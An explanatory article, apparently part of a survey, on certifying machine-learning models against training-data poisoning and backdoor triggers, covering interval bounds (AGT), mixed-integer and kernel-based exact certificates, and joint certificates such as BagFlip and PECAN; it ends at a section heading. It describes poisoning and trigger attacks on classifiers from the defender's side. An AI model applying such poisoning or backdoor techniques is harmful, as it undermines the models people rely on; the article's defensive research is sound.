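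Longer training shrinks the radius because the poisoned examples can influence the model at every step. By this formula, doubling the number of steps cuts the radius by about 30%, unless the extra training makes the models agree more often.

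## Can an ordinarily trained model be certified?

Differential privacy, smoothing and partitioning all require the trainer to change the learning algorithm, the data or the number of models. To certify a single model trained in the usual way, a developer needs a proof that covers every model the training run could have produced from any dataset the attacker could create.

Researchers have tried two approaches. One tracks how far poisoned data could move each parameter at each step of gradient descent. The other certifies a simpler model that makes the same predictions as the neural network when the network is extremely wide.

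### Keeping an interval around every parameter

*Abstract Gradient Training* describes a method of the same name (AGT) that stores a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Training starts from known values, so the two limits are equal at first. At each step, AGT calculates the range of updates that poisoned data could cause and widens the limits to include them all. At the end of training, the limits enclose every set of parameters that a permitted attack could have produced.

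To certify a prediction, AGT runs the test input through the network with intervals in place of single parameter values, which gives a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The parameter intervals are the same for every test input, so the trainer computes them only once for each poisoning budget.

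Suppose a spam filter has one parameter, θ, the score it gives to any email containing the word "invoice". A positive score means spam and a negative one means legitimate. The training set has ten emails with the word, eight labelled legitimate (y = −1) and two labelled spam (y = +1). The trainer minimises the squared error (θ − y)², whose gradient is 2(θ − y). Each step uses all ten emails and subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from θ.

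Training starts at θ = 0. Each legitimate email has a gradient of 2 and each spam email a gradient of −2, so the average is 1.2 and θ moves to −0.12. If an attacker can flip one label, the average could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 1.6, so θ lies between −0.16 and −0.08 after one step.

In the second step, the gradients are also ranges, because they depend on θ. The average gradient is at least 2 × (−0.16) + 0.8 = 0.48 and at most 2 × (−0.08) + 1.6 = 1.44. Writing L and U for the lower and upper limits, g for the average gradient and η for the learning rate (0.1 in this example), AGT's update is

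new θ_L = θ_L − ηg_U and new θ_U = θ_U − ηg_L.

This gives an interval from −0.304 to −0.128, which is entirely negative, so after two steps the filter's classification of emails with "invoice" is certified against one label flip.

In a neural network, AGT carries intervals forward through the layers to get the scores and backward to get the gradients. This takes about four times as much arithmetic as ordinary training, but in practice training usually takes less than twice as long.

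AGT, like the exact method of Sosnin and colleagues, assumes that the starting values, the order of the examples and the training settings are fixed, so its certificate covers one particular training run.

### Small changes and whole replacements

AGT covers two kinds of attack. In a bounded attack, the attacker may change up to n examples by limited amounts, as with the label flip above. For each example, AGT computes how much further the attacker could shift that example's gradient, then adds up the n largest shifts.

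In an unbounded attack, the attacker may replace up to n examples with anything. Suppose the filter counts how often "invoice" occurs in an email and multiplies the count by θ. An email that repeats the word 1,000 times and carries a spam label then has a gradient of −2,000 at θ = 0. The attacker can make the gradient as large as they like by repeating the word more often, so no finite interval would contain every possible gradient.

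The trainer prevents this by clipping, which replaces any gradient value above a limit κ with κ and any value below −κ with −κ. With κ = 5, the worst an attacker can do in the first step is replace one of the ten emails with one whose gradient is 5 or −5. The average gradient then lies between 0.5 and 1.9, which puts θ between −0.19 and −0.05. A smaller κ would give a narrower interval, but a κ below 2 would also clip the genuine emails and slow down learning.

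The certificate applies only to a model trained with gradient clipping, which is a small departure from ordinary training. DP-SGD also clips gradients, but AGT doesn't need the noise that DP-SGD adds.

The certificate assumes a fixed training order, so a replacement email must take the original's place in that order. Inserting an email could push later ones into different batches, which would break this assumption. A certificate for n replacements therefore doesn't cover 2n insertions, even though both produce a symmetric difference of 2n.

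### Why the intervals widen

If training in the one-parameter example continues, AGT's interval for θ after seven steps runs from about −0.99 to 0.04. Because the interval now includes positive values, AGT can no longer certify the verdict. Yet retraining with each possible single label flip gives values of θ between about −0.63 and −0.32, so no such flip could have made the filter block these emails.

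The error comes from treating θ and its gradient as if they could vary independently. In real training, a low θ has a low gradient, which keeps it from falling much further. But AGT combines the lowest θ with the gradient of the highest θ, so at every step the interval grows by a fifth of its current width, plus 0.08 for the flipped label.

AGT has further sources of error in networks with many parameters. For each parameter, it assumes the attacker chose the n examples that move that parameter the most, although a real attacker has to choose one set of examples for all parameters. It also lets the attacker choose n new examples in every batch. The certificate is still valid for n poisoned examples in the whole dataset, but it is pessimistic if those examples are spread over many batches.

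AGT therefore works best with small models, large batches and few passes through the data. It gives weaker results with more than two classes, because intervals are a poor fit for the loss function such classifiers normally use. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, the bounds can become useless within a few training steps on these tasks.

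### What interval bounds have certified

One of AGT's best results is on a dataset of about two million readings of household electricity use. The model was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, trained for a single pass in batches of up to 10,000. AGT gave a useful limit on the average error even when the attacker could make small changes to every example. Ensemble certificates that count poisoned examples can't do this, because the number they can tolerate is far smaller than the whole dataset. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees.

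On MNIST with flipped labels, AGT certified a linear classifier that used 32 features of each image and trained for only three steps. The calculation took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for an ensemble of 3,000 models. But partitioning gave stronger guarantees in every test, and AGT did better than Rosenfeld and colleagues' label smoothing only when few labels were flipped.

AGT can also certify fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a network trained on trusted data and adjusts part of it with new data. *Abstract Gradient Training* tests this on a network that classifies retinal scans as healthy or diseased. The network was first trained on scans without one rare abnormality. Then only its last layer was trained on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that abnormality and might be poisoned.

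The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch. With more, the developer would have a better guarantee by not fine-tuning. Changes to the images were harder to withstand. Altering each pixel by slightly more than 0.02 in about 500 scans per batch was enough to lower the certified accuracy to the original network's accuracy.

### Tighter constraints at each step

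MIBP-Cert, presented at NeurIPS 2025, addresses the main cause of widening in the one-parameter example. It describes a training step as a set of equations and inequalities, and a solver (an optimisation program) finds the lowest and highest value each parameter can take after that step. These values become the limits for the next step.

The name is short for mixed-integer bilinear programming. "Bilinear" means that the equations multiply unknowns together, such as a parameter and the signal it acts on. "Mixed-integer" means that some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a variable that is 1 if a network unit is active and 0 otherwise.

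In the example, the constraints require the θ in the gradient to be the same θ that the step updates. If m is the average label, the update simplifies to

new θ = 0.8θ + 0.2m.

One flip can move m from −0.6 to −0.8 or −0.4. The second step then gives an interval from −0.288 to −0.144, and real training could reach both ends. The interval never becomes wider than 0.4 or includes a positive value, however long training continues. With many parameters, the intervals can still widen, because bounding each parameter separately ignores which combinations of values can occur together.

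*Abstract Gradient Training* compares how much computation such constraints and plain intervals require on a classifier with ten parameters. The classifier trained on 128 points for 14 steps, and the attacker could flip one label. The table shows the combined width of the ten final intervals.

| Method | Combined width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact constraints, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
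| Exact constraints, five steps at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving one step at a time, as MIBP-Cert does, took about 130 times as long as using plain intervals and made the intervals about 40% narrower. Solving all the steps together gave exact limits, meaning that each was reached by some label flip. It was also faster than solving five steps at a time, likely in part because a single problem starts from known parameter values, whereas each later group of five starts from intervals that are already wide.

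Simpler constraints can save time but lose most of the benefit. Replacing every product with linear bounds and letting integer variables take fractional values allowed all 14 steps to be solved in 157 seconds, but the combined width was 207.7, slightly worse than solving one step at a time with exact constraints.

### Solving the whole training run exactly

Even exact limits on each parameter allow some combinations of values that no attack can produce. Sosnin and colleagues avoid this by putting the attack, the training steps and the model's performance on the test set in a single problem.

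As in Chen and colleagues' integer program, a variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes training example i and 0 if not. If the attacker can alter each feature by at most ε, the altered input x̃ᵢ must satisfy

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ,

which leaves the example untouched when sᵢ = 0. Further constraints calculate the gradients and parameters at every step and then the final model's prediction for each test input. The solver looks for the attack that causes the most errors on the test set. The result is a collective certificate.

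As it runs, the solver tracks the damage done by the worst attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, that attack is the worst possible and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible damage.

Sosnin and colleagues also retrain the model on many candidate datasets at once to find strong attacks quickly. When the budget of label flips is very small, they can settle the question by trying every possibility. With 100 training points and up to four flips, there are only about four million possibilities.

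They tested the method only on linear models and three small datasets. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, the solver found the exact answer within an hour for up to five label flips, but with six or more it ran out of time and gave only a bound. On a dataset of 320 diabetes patients, it found the worst way to alter 50 of the target values, which made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. AGT and similar methods certified 0% accuracy in every setting tested.

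Faster solvers may extend these results, but Gupta and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for label flips and linear classifiers, so no known method is efficient in every case.

### Replacing a very wide network with a kernel

The second approach uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, instead of following individual training steps. The neural tangent kernel bases this similarity on how training on one input affects the other. For example, if the same small change to a network's parameters raises its scores for two emails, the two emails count as similar.

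Formally, the kernel multiplies the gradients of the network's output for the two inputs and averages the result over the random starting values:

Q(x, x′) = E[∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

In an ordinary network, these similarities change during training. But the wider the network, the less each parameter has to move, and at infinite width the similarities stay fixed. If the labels are +1 and −1, the trained network's score for a new input t is then a weighted vote of the m training examples,

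α₁y₁Q(t, x₁) + α₂y₂Q(t, x₂) + … + αₘyₘQ(t, xₘ).

With a suitable loss function, the weights α are those of a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier that is much easier to analyse. Each weight lies between 0 and a constant C, which the trainer chooses to limit the influence of any one example.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) used this in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* to build QPCert, which covers small changes to the inputs. These changes alter the similarities, so QPCert first calculates the lowest and highest value each similarity could take. It then replaces the SVM's training with the conditions that the best weights must satisfy, and a solver finds how far an attack could move the score towards the other label.

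This problem has two yes-or-no variables for each labelled example, however large the network is. QPCert therefore suits tasks with few labels. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as research papers using the features of each item and its neighbours.

In tests with ten labelled items per class, QPCert could certify some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled item. Networks that used the links between items had higher certified accuracy than one that ignored them. On artificial graphs, more links helped against small changes but made large changes more damaging. QPCert is sound, but it is not exact because it lets each similarity vary independently. Its certificates were close to the damage done by real attacks for small changes and looser for large ones.

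### Exact certificates for flipped labels

The kernel depends only on the inputs, so flipping labels leaves it unchanged. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) uses this fact to build LabelCert, which gives exact certificates for infinitely wide networks. It can certify either a single prediction or a whole test set against one poisoned dataset.

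Exact certificates also allow fair comparisons between types of neural network, whereas a certificate that is only sound might be looser for one type than for another. On the Karate Club network, a small social network often used as a test case, Sabanayagam and colleagues found that one flipped label could cut the accuracy of a common graph neural network by 50%. A simplified version without nonlinear units was much more robust. Across all their datasets, the damage to most neural networks stopped growing over a range of medium-sized attack budgets.

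LabelCert is slow because the weights α depend on the labels. Each set of label flips could change them, so the solver has to handle the attack and the SVM's training together. This problem is NP-hard, and LabelCert is practical only for datasets with a few hundred labelled examples.

ScaLabelCert, which *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* introduces, removes this dependence by choosing a small enough C. If, for every training example i,

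|Q(xᵢ, x₁)| + |Q(xᵢ, x₂)| + … + |Q(xᵢ, xₘ)| ≤ 1/C,

then every weight equals C, whatever the labels are. The loss function penalises any training example whose score is less than 1 in the direction of its label. Since no weight can exceed C, the condition keeps every score at or below 1. Raising a weight therefore never hurts, and all of them rise to the maximum.

With equal weights, the prediction depends only on the sign of the sum of yᵢQ(t, xᵢ). Suppose five legitimate emails have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 to a new email, and two spam emails have similarities of 0.4 and 0.2. The legitimate similarities add up to 2.2 and the spam similarities to 0.6, so the legitimate label leads by 1.6. Flipping a legitimate email's label reduces the lead by twice that email's similarity. The best attack flips the email with the largest similarity first, which cuts the lead to 0.4. Flipping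 the next largest changes the prediction to spam, so the certified radius is one flip.

ScaLabelCert runs in polynomial time because it only sorts the examples and counts flips until the prediction changes. This is consistent with the result of Gupta and colleagues because ScaLabelCert solves a special case in which flipped labels can't change the weights. With more than two classes, it can still find the exact radius of a single network in polynomial time.

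The same idea works for networks trained to minimise squared error with a penalty on large weights. Their predictions are sums of the labels multiplied by coefficients that depend only on the inputs, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear classifier. But this version needs the similarity between every pair of training examples, which is about 169 million values for the 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s and 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. The SVM version needs only the similarities between the test input and the training examples, which is why it could certify a single network trained on all of CIFAR-10.

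A small C also restricts what the model can learn. Every training example gets the same weight, so the model can't give more weight to informative examples or less to misleading ones. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports that accuracy remains competitive, but the networks in its tests started from features that another network had already learned without labels.

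### When the attacker can change links

QPCert and LabelCert both assume that the links in a graph are trustworthy. An attacker who adds a false citation between two papers changes which features the network combines, and neither certificate covers this. The partitioning method that Gosch and colleagues published in 2026 covers this attack, but it uses an ensemble instead of a single network.

The method can split links, labels or both among the base models. Splitting the links leaves each model with very few. On Cora-ML, the network of research papers, almost no links remain once there are more than 50 partitions. The base models then do no better than a model that ignores links, which is already immune to false ones.

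Gosch and colleagues have each base model predict likely missing links from the links in its own partition and add them before training. When they split the labels, they spread the known labels to neighbouring papers, then train a model and add its most confident predictions as further labels. The usual partitioning theorem still applies. If the attacker can change both links and labels, the certificate holds up to a limit on the total number of changes.

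### From infinite width to real networks

The table shows the scale at which each single-model method was tested and whether its guarantee applies directly to a finite-width network.

| Method | Model in the largest tests | Data | Finite width? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | image network with four convolutional layers, of which only the later dense layers were fine-tuned | 31,573 driving images | yes |
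| Exact constraints, one step at a time | linear classifier with ten parameters | 128 artificial points | yes |
| Exact constraints for training and testing | linear model | 320 diabetes patients | yes |
| QPCert | graph networks of infinite width | 20 labelled and 4,640 unlabelled Wikipedia articles | approximately |
| LabelCert | graph networks of infinite width | up to a few hundred labels | approximately |
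| ScaLabelCert | infinitely wide network with one hidden layer | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | approximately |

ScaLabelCert handles far more labelled data than the other exact methods, but its CIFAR-10 network has no nonlinear units and so can compute only a linear function of the features it receives.

For the three kernel methods, "approximately" means that a wide network's output is close to the SVM's with high probability. If the narrowest layer has w units, the difference is at most a constant times (ln w)/√w. Going from 1,000 units to a million reduces this bound by a factor of about 16. How wide a particular network has to be also depends on the constant.

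The difference between the SVM and the real network matters most for exact certificates. ScaLabelCert counts the flips needed to bring the SVM's score to zero, so an attack that uses the whole certified radius may leave that score barely on the correct side of zero. The real network's score could already be on the other side. To certify the real network, the trainer would need to stop counting while the SVM's score was still further from zero than the two models' scores could differ. The trainer can avoid this problem by predicting with the SVM, since its certificates hold without any assumption about width.

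## Do the guarantees cover backdoor triggers?

A backdoor attack changes both the training set and the input the model later receives. Most of the certificates described so far cover changes only to the training set. They still apply to an input with a trigger, but they guarantee less than a user might expect.

### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose an attacker adds 15 photographs to the training set of a system that recognises road signs. Each shows a stop sign with a yellow sticker and has the label "speed limit". The attacker later puts the same kind of sticker on a real stop sign. Let x be a photograph of the plain sign and x + t the same photograph with the sticker.

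If the trainer uses DPA and the certified radius for the stickered photograph is 20, then

f(U, x + t) = f(D, x + t) for every dataset U within distance 20 of D.

The clean set is at distance 15, so a model trained on it would give the stickered sign the same label. If that label is "stop", the attack has failed. But a sticker can also fool an unpoisoned model, for instance by hiding part of the lettering. The certified label may then be "speed limit", and the certificate is still true because the 15 photographs didn't cause the mistake. Wang and Feizi therefore write that ensembles such as DPA protect against backdoors only if the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

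The radius must also be computed for x + t. An ensemble of 50 models might vote 45 to 5 for "stop" on the plain sign and 28 to 22 on the stickered one, which reduces the radius from 20 to 3. Certified accuracy on ordinary test photographs does not measure this drop.

An experiment in *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) shows how often a trigger can work by itself. The experiment used EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training programs, and altered 0.1% of them to plant a backdoor. The trigger changes up to three features of a piece of malware, chosen because they strongly influence whether a model classifies a program as harmless.

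A DPA ensemble of 3,000 models wrongly certified 24.87% of the triggered malware as harmless, compared with 1.97% of the malware without triggers. These certificates covered the full amount of poison, so by DPA's theorem, an ensemble trained on the clean set would have made the same mistakes. The three changed features were therefore enough to get those programs misclassified even without poisoning.

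### Bounding both changes at once

A joint certificate limits the training changes and the trigger together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* defines it with two budgets, R for the training set and ρ for the test input:

f(U, x′) = f(D, x) for every U within distance R of D and every x′ within distance ρ of x.

The right-hand side now contains the plain sign, so the certificate also rules out a sticker that fools a clean model. This is harder to prove because, even with R = 0, the model has to withstand every permitted change to the test input. The trainer also has to assume a maximum size for the trigger, which a training-only certificate doesn't require.

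The trainer may have only the poisoned data and the triggered input. A certificate calculated from these also covers the clean data and the input without the trigger, provided that the distance between datasets and the distance between inputs are each the same in both directions. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their method.

### RAB and the size of its budget

Weber and colleagues designed RAB for backdoors, and their general theorem covers an attacker who changes the training images and the test image together. If the trainer added independent Gaussian noise to both, the trigger would count towards the same norm budget as the changes to the training images.

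But the certificate RAB uses in practice bounds only the changes to the training data. The noise RAB adds to a test image is fixed for each trained model, so it doesn't protect against the trigger, though it does make the models more accurate. RAB's certificate therefore compares two models on the same stickered sign, as DPA's does.

RAB also assumes that the labels are the same in both datasets. If the attacker has labelled stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs, the certificate compares the actual model with one trained on the same signs without the stickers but still mislabelled. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction matches that of a model trained on correct labels.

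Weber and colleagues tested RAB with weak triggers of norm 0.1, equivalent to changing one grey pixel by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images and 1% of ImageNette. The table gives results for a one-pixel trigger, counting only the test images on which the attack fooled an ordinary network. The accuracies in the last two columns were measured under this attack and are not guaranteed under others.

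| Dataset | RAB, certified accuracy | RAB, measured accuracy | Best of three filtering defences, measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.5% | 41.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.5% | 42.9% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 15.9% | 38.6% | 47.8% |

The small training sets matter because the norm budget is shared by all the images. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models, as in the MNIST test, the largest possible radius is about 1.23. That covers about 150 images with a trigger of norm 0.1, but only one image if the trigger turns one pixel from black to white. For this reason, Levine and Feizi criticised RAB's certificates as covering only very small changes.

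### BagFlip

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) counts changed features instead of measuring a norm. The attacker may change up to s features in each of up to r training examples, and up to s features of the test input. One version also lets the attacker flip training labels, with each flip counting as one of the s changes to that example. The attacker can't insert or delete examples.

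BagFlip trains each model on a random subsample, as bagging does, but first randomly changes some of the features in that subsample. It changes features of the test input in the same way. The subsampling leaves most altered examples out of most models' training data, and the random changes help hide the trigger.

Suppose every pixel is black or white, and the noise leaves each pixel's colour unchanged with probability 0.8. The trigger turns one black pixel white. That pixel is black in 80% of the noisy copies of the original image but in 20% of the noisy copies of the triggered one.

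If "stop" gets 95% of the votes on the original image, the worst case is a classifier that relies on this pixel as much as that share allows. It predicts "stop" whenever the pixel is black and 75% of the time when it is white. On the triggered image, "stop" then gets 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 80% of the votes and still wins. The certificate would fail if the original share were 87.5% or less.

Altered training images add to the attacker's advantage in the same way, but only in subsamples that contain them. In the earlier MNIST example, about 15% of subsamples did. BagFlip combines the two effects by grouping possible outcomes according to how much more likely each is with clean data than with attacked data. Leaving out the rare subsamples with many altered images slightly weakens the certificate but cuts preparation time on MNIST from 85 hours to two.

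Zhang and colleagues call RAB's certificates "practically ineffective" and compare RAB with BagFlip on a one-pixel trigger of any brightness. On images of handwritten 0s and 1s, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 95.8% when the attacker could alter 1.5% of the training images and 91.9% at 3%, while RAB's was 0% at both levels.

On two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip certified 34.6% with 0.1% of the images altered, and RAB again certified nothing. A classifier that always gave the same answer would do better, at about 50%. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, BagFlip's certified radii against backdoors were almost zero.

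BagFlip's advantage over ordinary bagging also depends on how many pixels the attacker can change in each image. In tests without a trigger, when the attacker could change one pixel in each of 1% of the MNIST training images, BagFlip certified 46.2% of test images and ordinary bagging certified none. When the attacker could change eight pixels per image, ordinary bagging did better.

### PECAN

PECAN combines DPA with an existing method for certifying a trained network against changes to its input. The attacker may insert or delete up to r training examples and change the test input within a chosen limit, such as one feature.

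The trainer partitions the data and trains the networks as in DPA. For a new input, the program CROWN-IBP calculates limits on each network's output over all permitted triggers, much as AGT calculates limits on parameters. If these limits show that no trigger can change a network's label, that network's vote is certified. PECAN assumes the attacker controls every uncertified vote.

Suppose 36 of 50 networks vote "stop" and 14 vote "speed limit". CROWN-IBP certifies 30 of the "stop" votes and five of the "speed limit" votes, leaving 15 uncertified. In the worst case, the trigger turns all 15 into votes for "speed limit", and the result is 30 to 20. Poisoning can then switch up to five more networks before "stop" loses its lead. The joint radius is therefore 5 if ties go to "stop", compared with 11 for DPA without a trigger. In general, with N₁ certified votes for the winner, N₂ for the rival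 and N₃ uncertified votes, the radius is

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. PECAN uses no random sampling, so there is no chance of a false certificate.

The published formula takes N₂ from the label with the second-most votes, which can overstate the radius when there are more than two labels. Suppose "stop" has 30 votes, all certified, "speed limit" has 11, of which two are certified, and "give way" has nine, all certified. The formula gives a radius of 9, but nine changes plus a trigger could leave "stop" with 21 votes and "give way" with 27. Taking N₂ from the rival with the most certified votes corrects this and gives a radius of 6. The error could make the published figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 slightly too high, but it can't affect EMBER, which has two labels.

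With a one-feature trigger, PECAN had much higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER. On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 partitions did better when the attacker could alter less than about 0.63% of the training set. Between about 1% and 1.6%, only BagFlip certified any predictions. The comparison disadvantages PECAN, because an altered image counts as two changes for PECAN but one for BagFlip.

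PECAN's radii on CIFAR-10 are still small. With 100 partitions, it can certify against at most 25 altered images, or 0.05% of the training set. It used simple networks with four fully connected layers because CROWN-IBP certifies fewer votes in deeper networks. With a stronger program and 100 larger networks, certifying one TinyImageNet image took 42 minutes.

### PECAN against a real malware attack

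The next table gives measured results only for the malware attack described earlier, so the uncertified defences might do worse against another attack. For DPA and PECAN, "no certified answer" means that the radius was smaller than the amount of poison used. CROWN-IBP does not account for poisoning, so in its case the phrase means only that a three-feature trigger might change the network's label.

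| Defence | Malware accepted as harmless | Malware detected | No certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.37% | 33.63% | – |
| Isolation Forest, the best of five uncertified defences | 36.33% | 63.67% | – |
| CROWN-IBP on one network | 6.58% | 29.05% | 64.38% |
| DPA | 24.87% | 19.59% | 55.54% |
| PECAN | 1.18% | 21.39% | 77.43% |

PECAN let through very little malware, mainly because it gave no certified answer for more than three quarters of the malware. A company would need some other way to check those programs. When Zhang and colleagues used the ensemble's vote for every program, certified or not, 25.47% of the malware got through, which is still less than with any of the uncertified defences.

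Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA) gives each model different features instead of different training examples, so a fixed trigger reaches only the few models that use its features. In tests, FPA detected 34.26% of the malware and accepted 0.72%, better than PECAN on both counts. When the attack used three different triggers, FPA detected only 13.10%, compared with PECAN's 26.99%. FPA's guarantee also doesn't cover flipped labels or inserted examples.

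### Combining noise from training and testing

BagFlip needed a new proof and a new algorithm for its particular combination of subsampling and noise. The 2026 paper on the primal-dual perspective uses two equivalent descriptions of differential privacy to give a general way to combine a random training method with random noise on the test input.

In the primal description, an observer sees the output of a random procedure and guesses whether it started from the original data or the attacked data. Reducing one kind of wrong guess increases the other, and a curve records the best possible trade-off. This curve gives the certificate directly, because if the attack changed a classifier's votes a lot, those votes could be used to tell the two datasets apart. But the curve is usually too hard to compute when two different procedures are combined.

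The dual description is the privacy profile, which gives the smallest δ for each ε. Profiles are much easier to combine. Each procedure has a "privacy loss", the logarithm of how much more likely an output is with one dataset than with the other. When the procedures use independent noise, their losses add up, and existing software can calculate the distribution of the total. With two labels and a vote share of p for the winner, the prediction is certified if some ε satisfies

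e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)) > 1/2.

The paper applies this to DPA by treating it as a procedure that picks one of N partitions at random. R insertions and deletions can affect at most R of them. If δ₀ is the privacy profile of the noise on the test input, the combined profile for ε ≥ 0 is

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)δ₀(ε).

With 100 partitions, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on the test image, and a 95% vote share, the certificate covers 44 insertions and deletions if there is no trigger. It covers 38 if the trigger's norm is at most 0.25, and 27 if it is at most 0.5. The trainer trains the 100 models only once but has to estimate the vote share from a sample of noisy test images, so the certificate could be false.

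The same method works for DP-SGD. Training behaves roughly like one large addition of Gaussian noise, and the combined effect of poison and trigger is the square root of the sum of their squared effects. For the CIFAR-10 training run described earlier, a 99% vote share certified about 48 insertions and deletions without a trigger. Allowing a trigger whose norm equals the σ of the test noise reduces this to about 44, and doubling the trigger's norm reduces it to about 24. Unlike DPA, DP-SGD needs many trained models to estimate the vote share.

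The paper reports joint certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for both training methods. It doesn't compare them with BagFlip or PECAN, so it is unclear which is strongest where their threat models overlap. It uses a larger network than PECAN does, a ResNet-18 that others had pretrained on ImageNet, so it must assume that the ImageNet images are trustworthy.

| Method | Training changes covered | Trigger covered | Can a certificate be false? |
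|---|---|---|---|
| RAB | small changes to images, with one norm budget for the whole set | only if it wouldn't fool the clean model | yes |
| BagFlip | up to s features in each of r examples | up to s features | yes |
| PECAN | r insertions and deletions | limited number of features, or limited norm | no |
| DPA or DP-SGD with test noise | R insertions and deletions | limited norm | yes |

### Stickers large enough to see

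The joint certificates work only for small triggers. Suppose a sticker covers 8 by 8 pixels of a colour photograph and changes each of the 192 colour values by 0.5, half the brightness range. The change has a norm of about 6.9. Even with a 99% vote share and no poisoned training data, certifying the label would take test noise with a σ of about 3. That is three times the difference between black and white, so the photograph would be unrecognisable. Counting changed features instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the sticker changes 192, while BagFlip's backdoor tests allowed one and PECAN's allowed at most three.

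For a trigger of this size, a training-only certificate is often the only one available, so the developer has to check separately whether the sticker makes a clean model misclassify signs. The developer can train a model on a small set of trusted photographs and test it on signs with stickers, but this covers only the stickers the developer thought to try.

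## What can be guaranteed about average accuracy?

Researchers studied average error before they developed pointwise certificates. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, traces this work to Leslie Valiant's 1985 analysis of learning when an adversary controls part of the training data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated bounds on average error for particular datasets two years before Antidote's pointwise proofs.

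### Filtering outliers and bounding the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a defender who deletes outliers and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the defence and the clean set, and can add examples but not alter or delete any. The poisoning budget ε is a fraction of the clean set's size, so ε = 0.3 allows 3,000 malicious emails on top of 10,000 clean ones.

The defender's filter applies two tests. The first rejects any example too far from the centre of its class, which is the average of all examples with that label. The second measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, so it can catch an email labelled legitimate that lies far on the spam side. The examples that pass both tests make up the feasible set, F.

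Training minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for examples the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin and grows as they move towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so a model with an average loss of 0.07 misclassifies at most 7% of examples.

To bound the damage, pick any candidate model θ. With n clean examples, let

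U(θ) = (1/n)(ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y),

where ℓ is the loss and the maximum runs over all examples (x, y) in F. The first part is θ's average loss on the clean set, and the second is the most that poison could add.

The trained model's average loss on the clean set can't exceed U(θ), for three reasons:

- Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples is at most its loss on the clean and poisoned examples together.
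- Training minimises that combined loss, so θ's combined loss is at least as large.
- The poison adds at most ε times the worst loss in F to θ's combined loss.

For example, if θ has an average loss of 0.02 on clean emails and a loss of at most 0.2 on any email that passes the filter, then U(θ) = 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The trained model therefore misclassifies at most 8% of the clean emails. Without a filter, an attacker might submit emails with a loss of 50, which would make the bound useless.

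Every candidate gives a valid bound, so the defender looks for the one with the lowest U.

### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

This search also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the example in F with the largest loss under the current candidate, then adjusts the candidate to reduce U. After εn steps, it has found εn examples, which is the attacker's full budget.

The attacker tries to maximise a loss that training then minimises, which makes this a minimax problem. Because the hinge loss is convex, and so has no poor local minima, Steinhardt and colleagues can prove that the attack nearly matches the bound. The gap between the lowest U and the combined loss the attack causes is at most the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the extra loss from using the changing candidates instead of the best fixed model, and its average shrinks towards zero as the number of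 steps grows.

A large U therefore usually reflects a real weakness, whereas a method such as AGT may fail to certify a robust model because its intervals are too wide. But the match is for the combined loss, some of which may come from the poisoned examples instead of the clean ones.

### What the certificate assumes

One of the certificate's two approximations is to treat the loss on the clean training set as the loss on new data, which fails if the attack makes the model overfit. Steinhardt and colleagues show that limiting the size of the model's parameters keeps the two losses close, but their published figures don't include a margin for the remaining difference. By the formula they cite, a strict bound at 99% confidence would have to add at least about three percentage points for the 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and at least about eight for Dogfish.

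The certificate also assumes that the defender trains on the whole clean set, although the filter deletes some genuine examples. This matters little if the filter is lenient, but Steinhardt and colleagues' example thresholds remove 30% of the data.

Calculating U requires the clean set, which a defender with poisoned data doesn't have, whereas DPA's radius is calculated from the observed set. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using U to test a defence on trusted data before applying that defence elsewhere. Their proof also doesn't extend to neural networks, because an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum.

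### Known and estimated class centres

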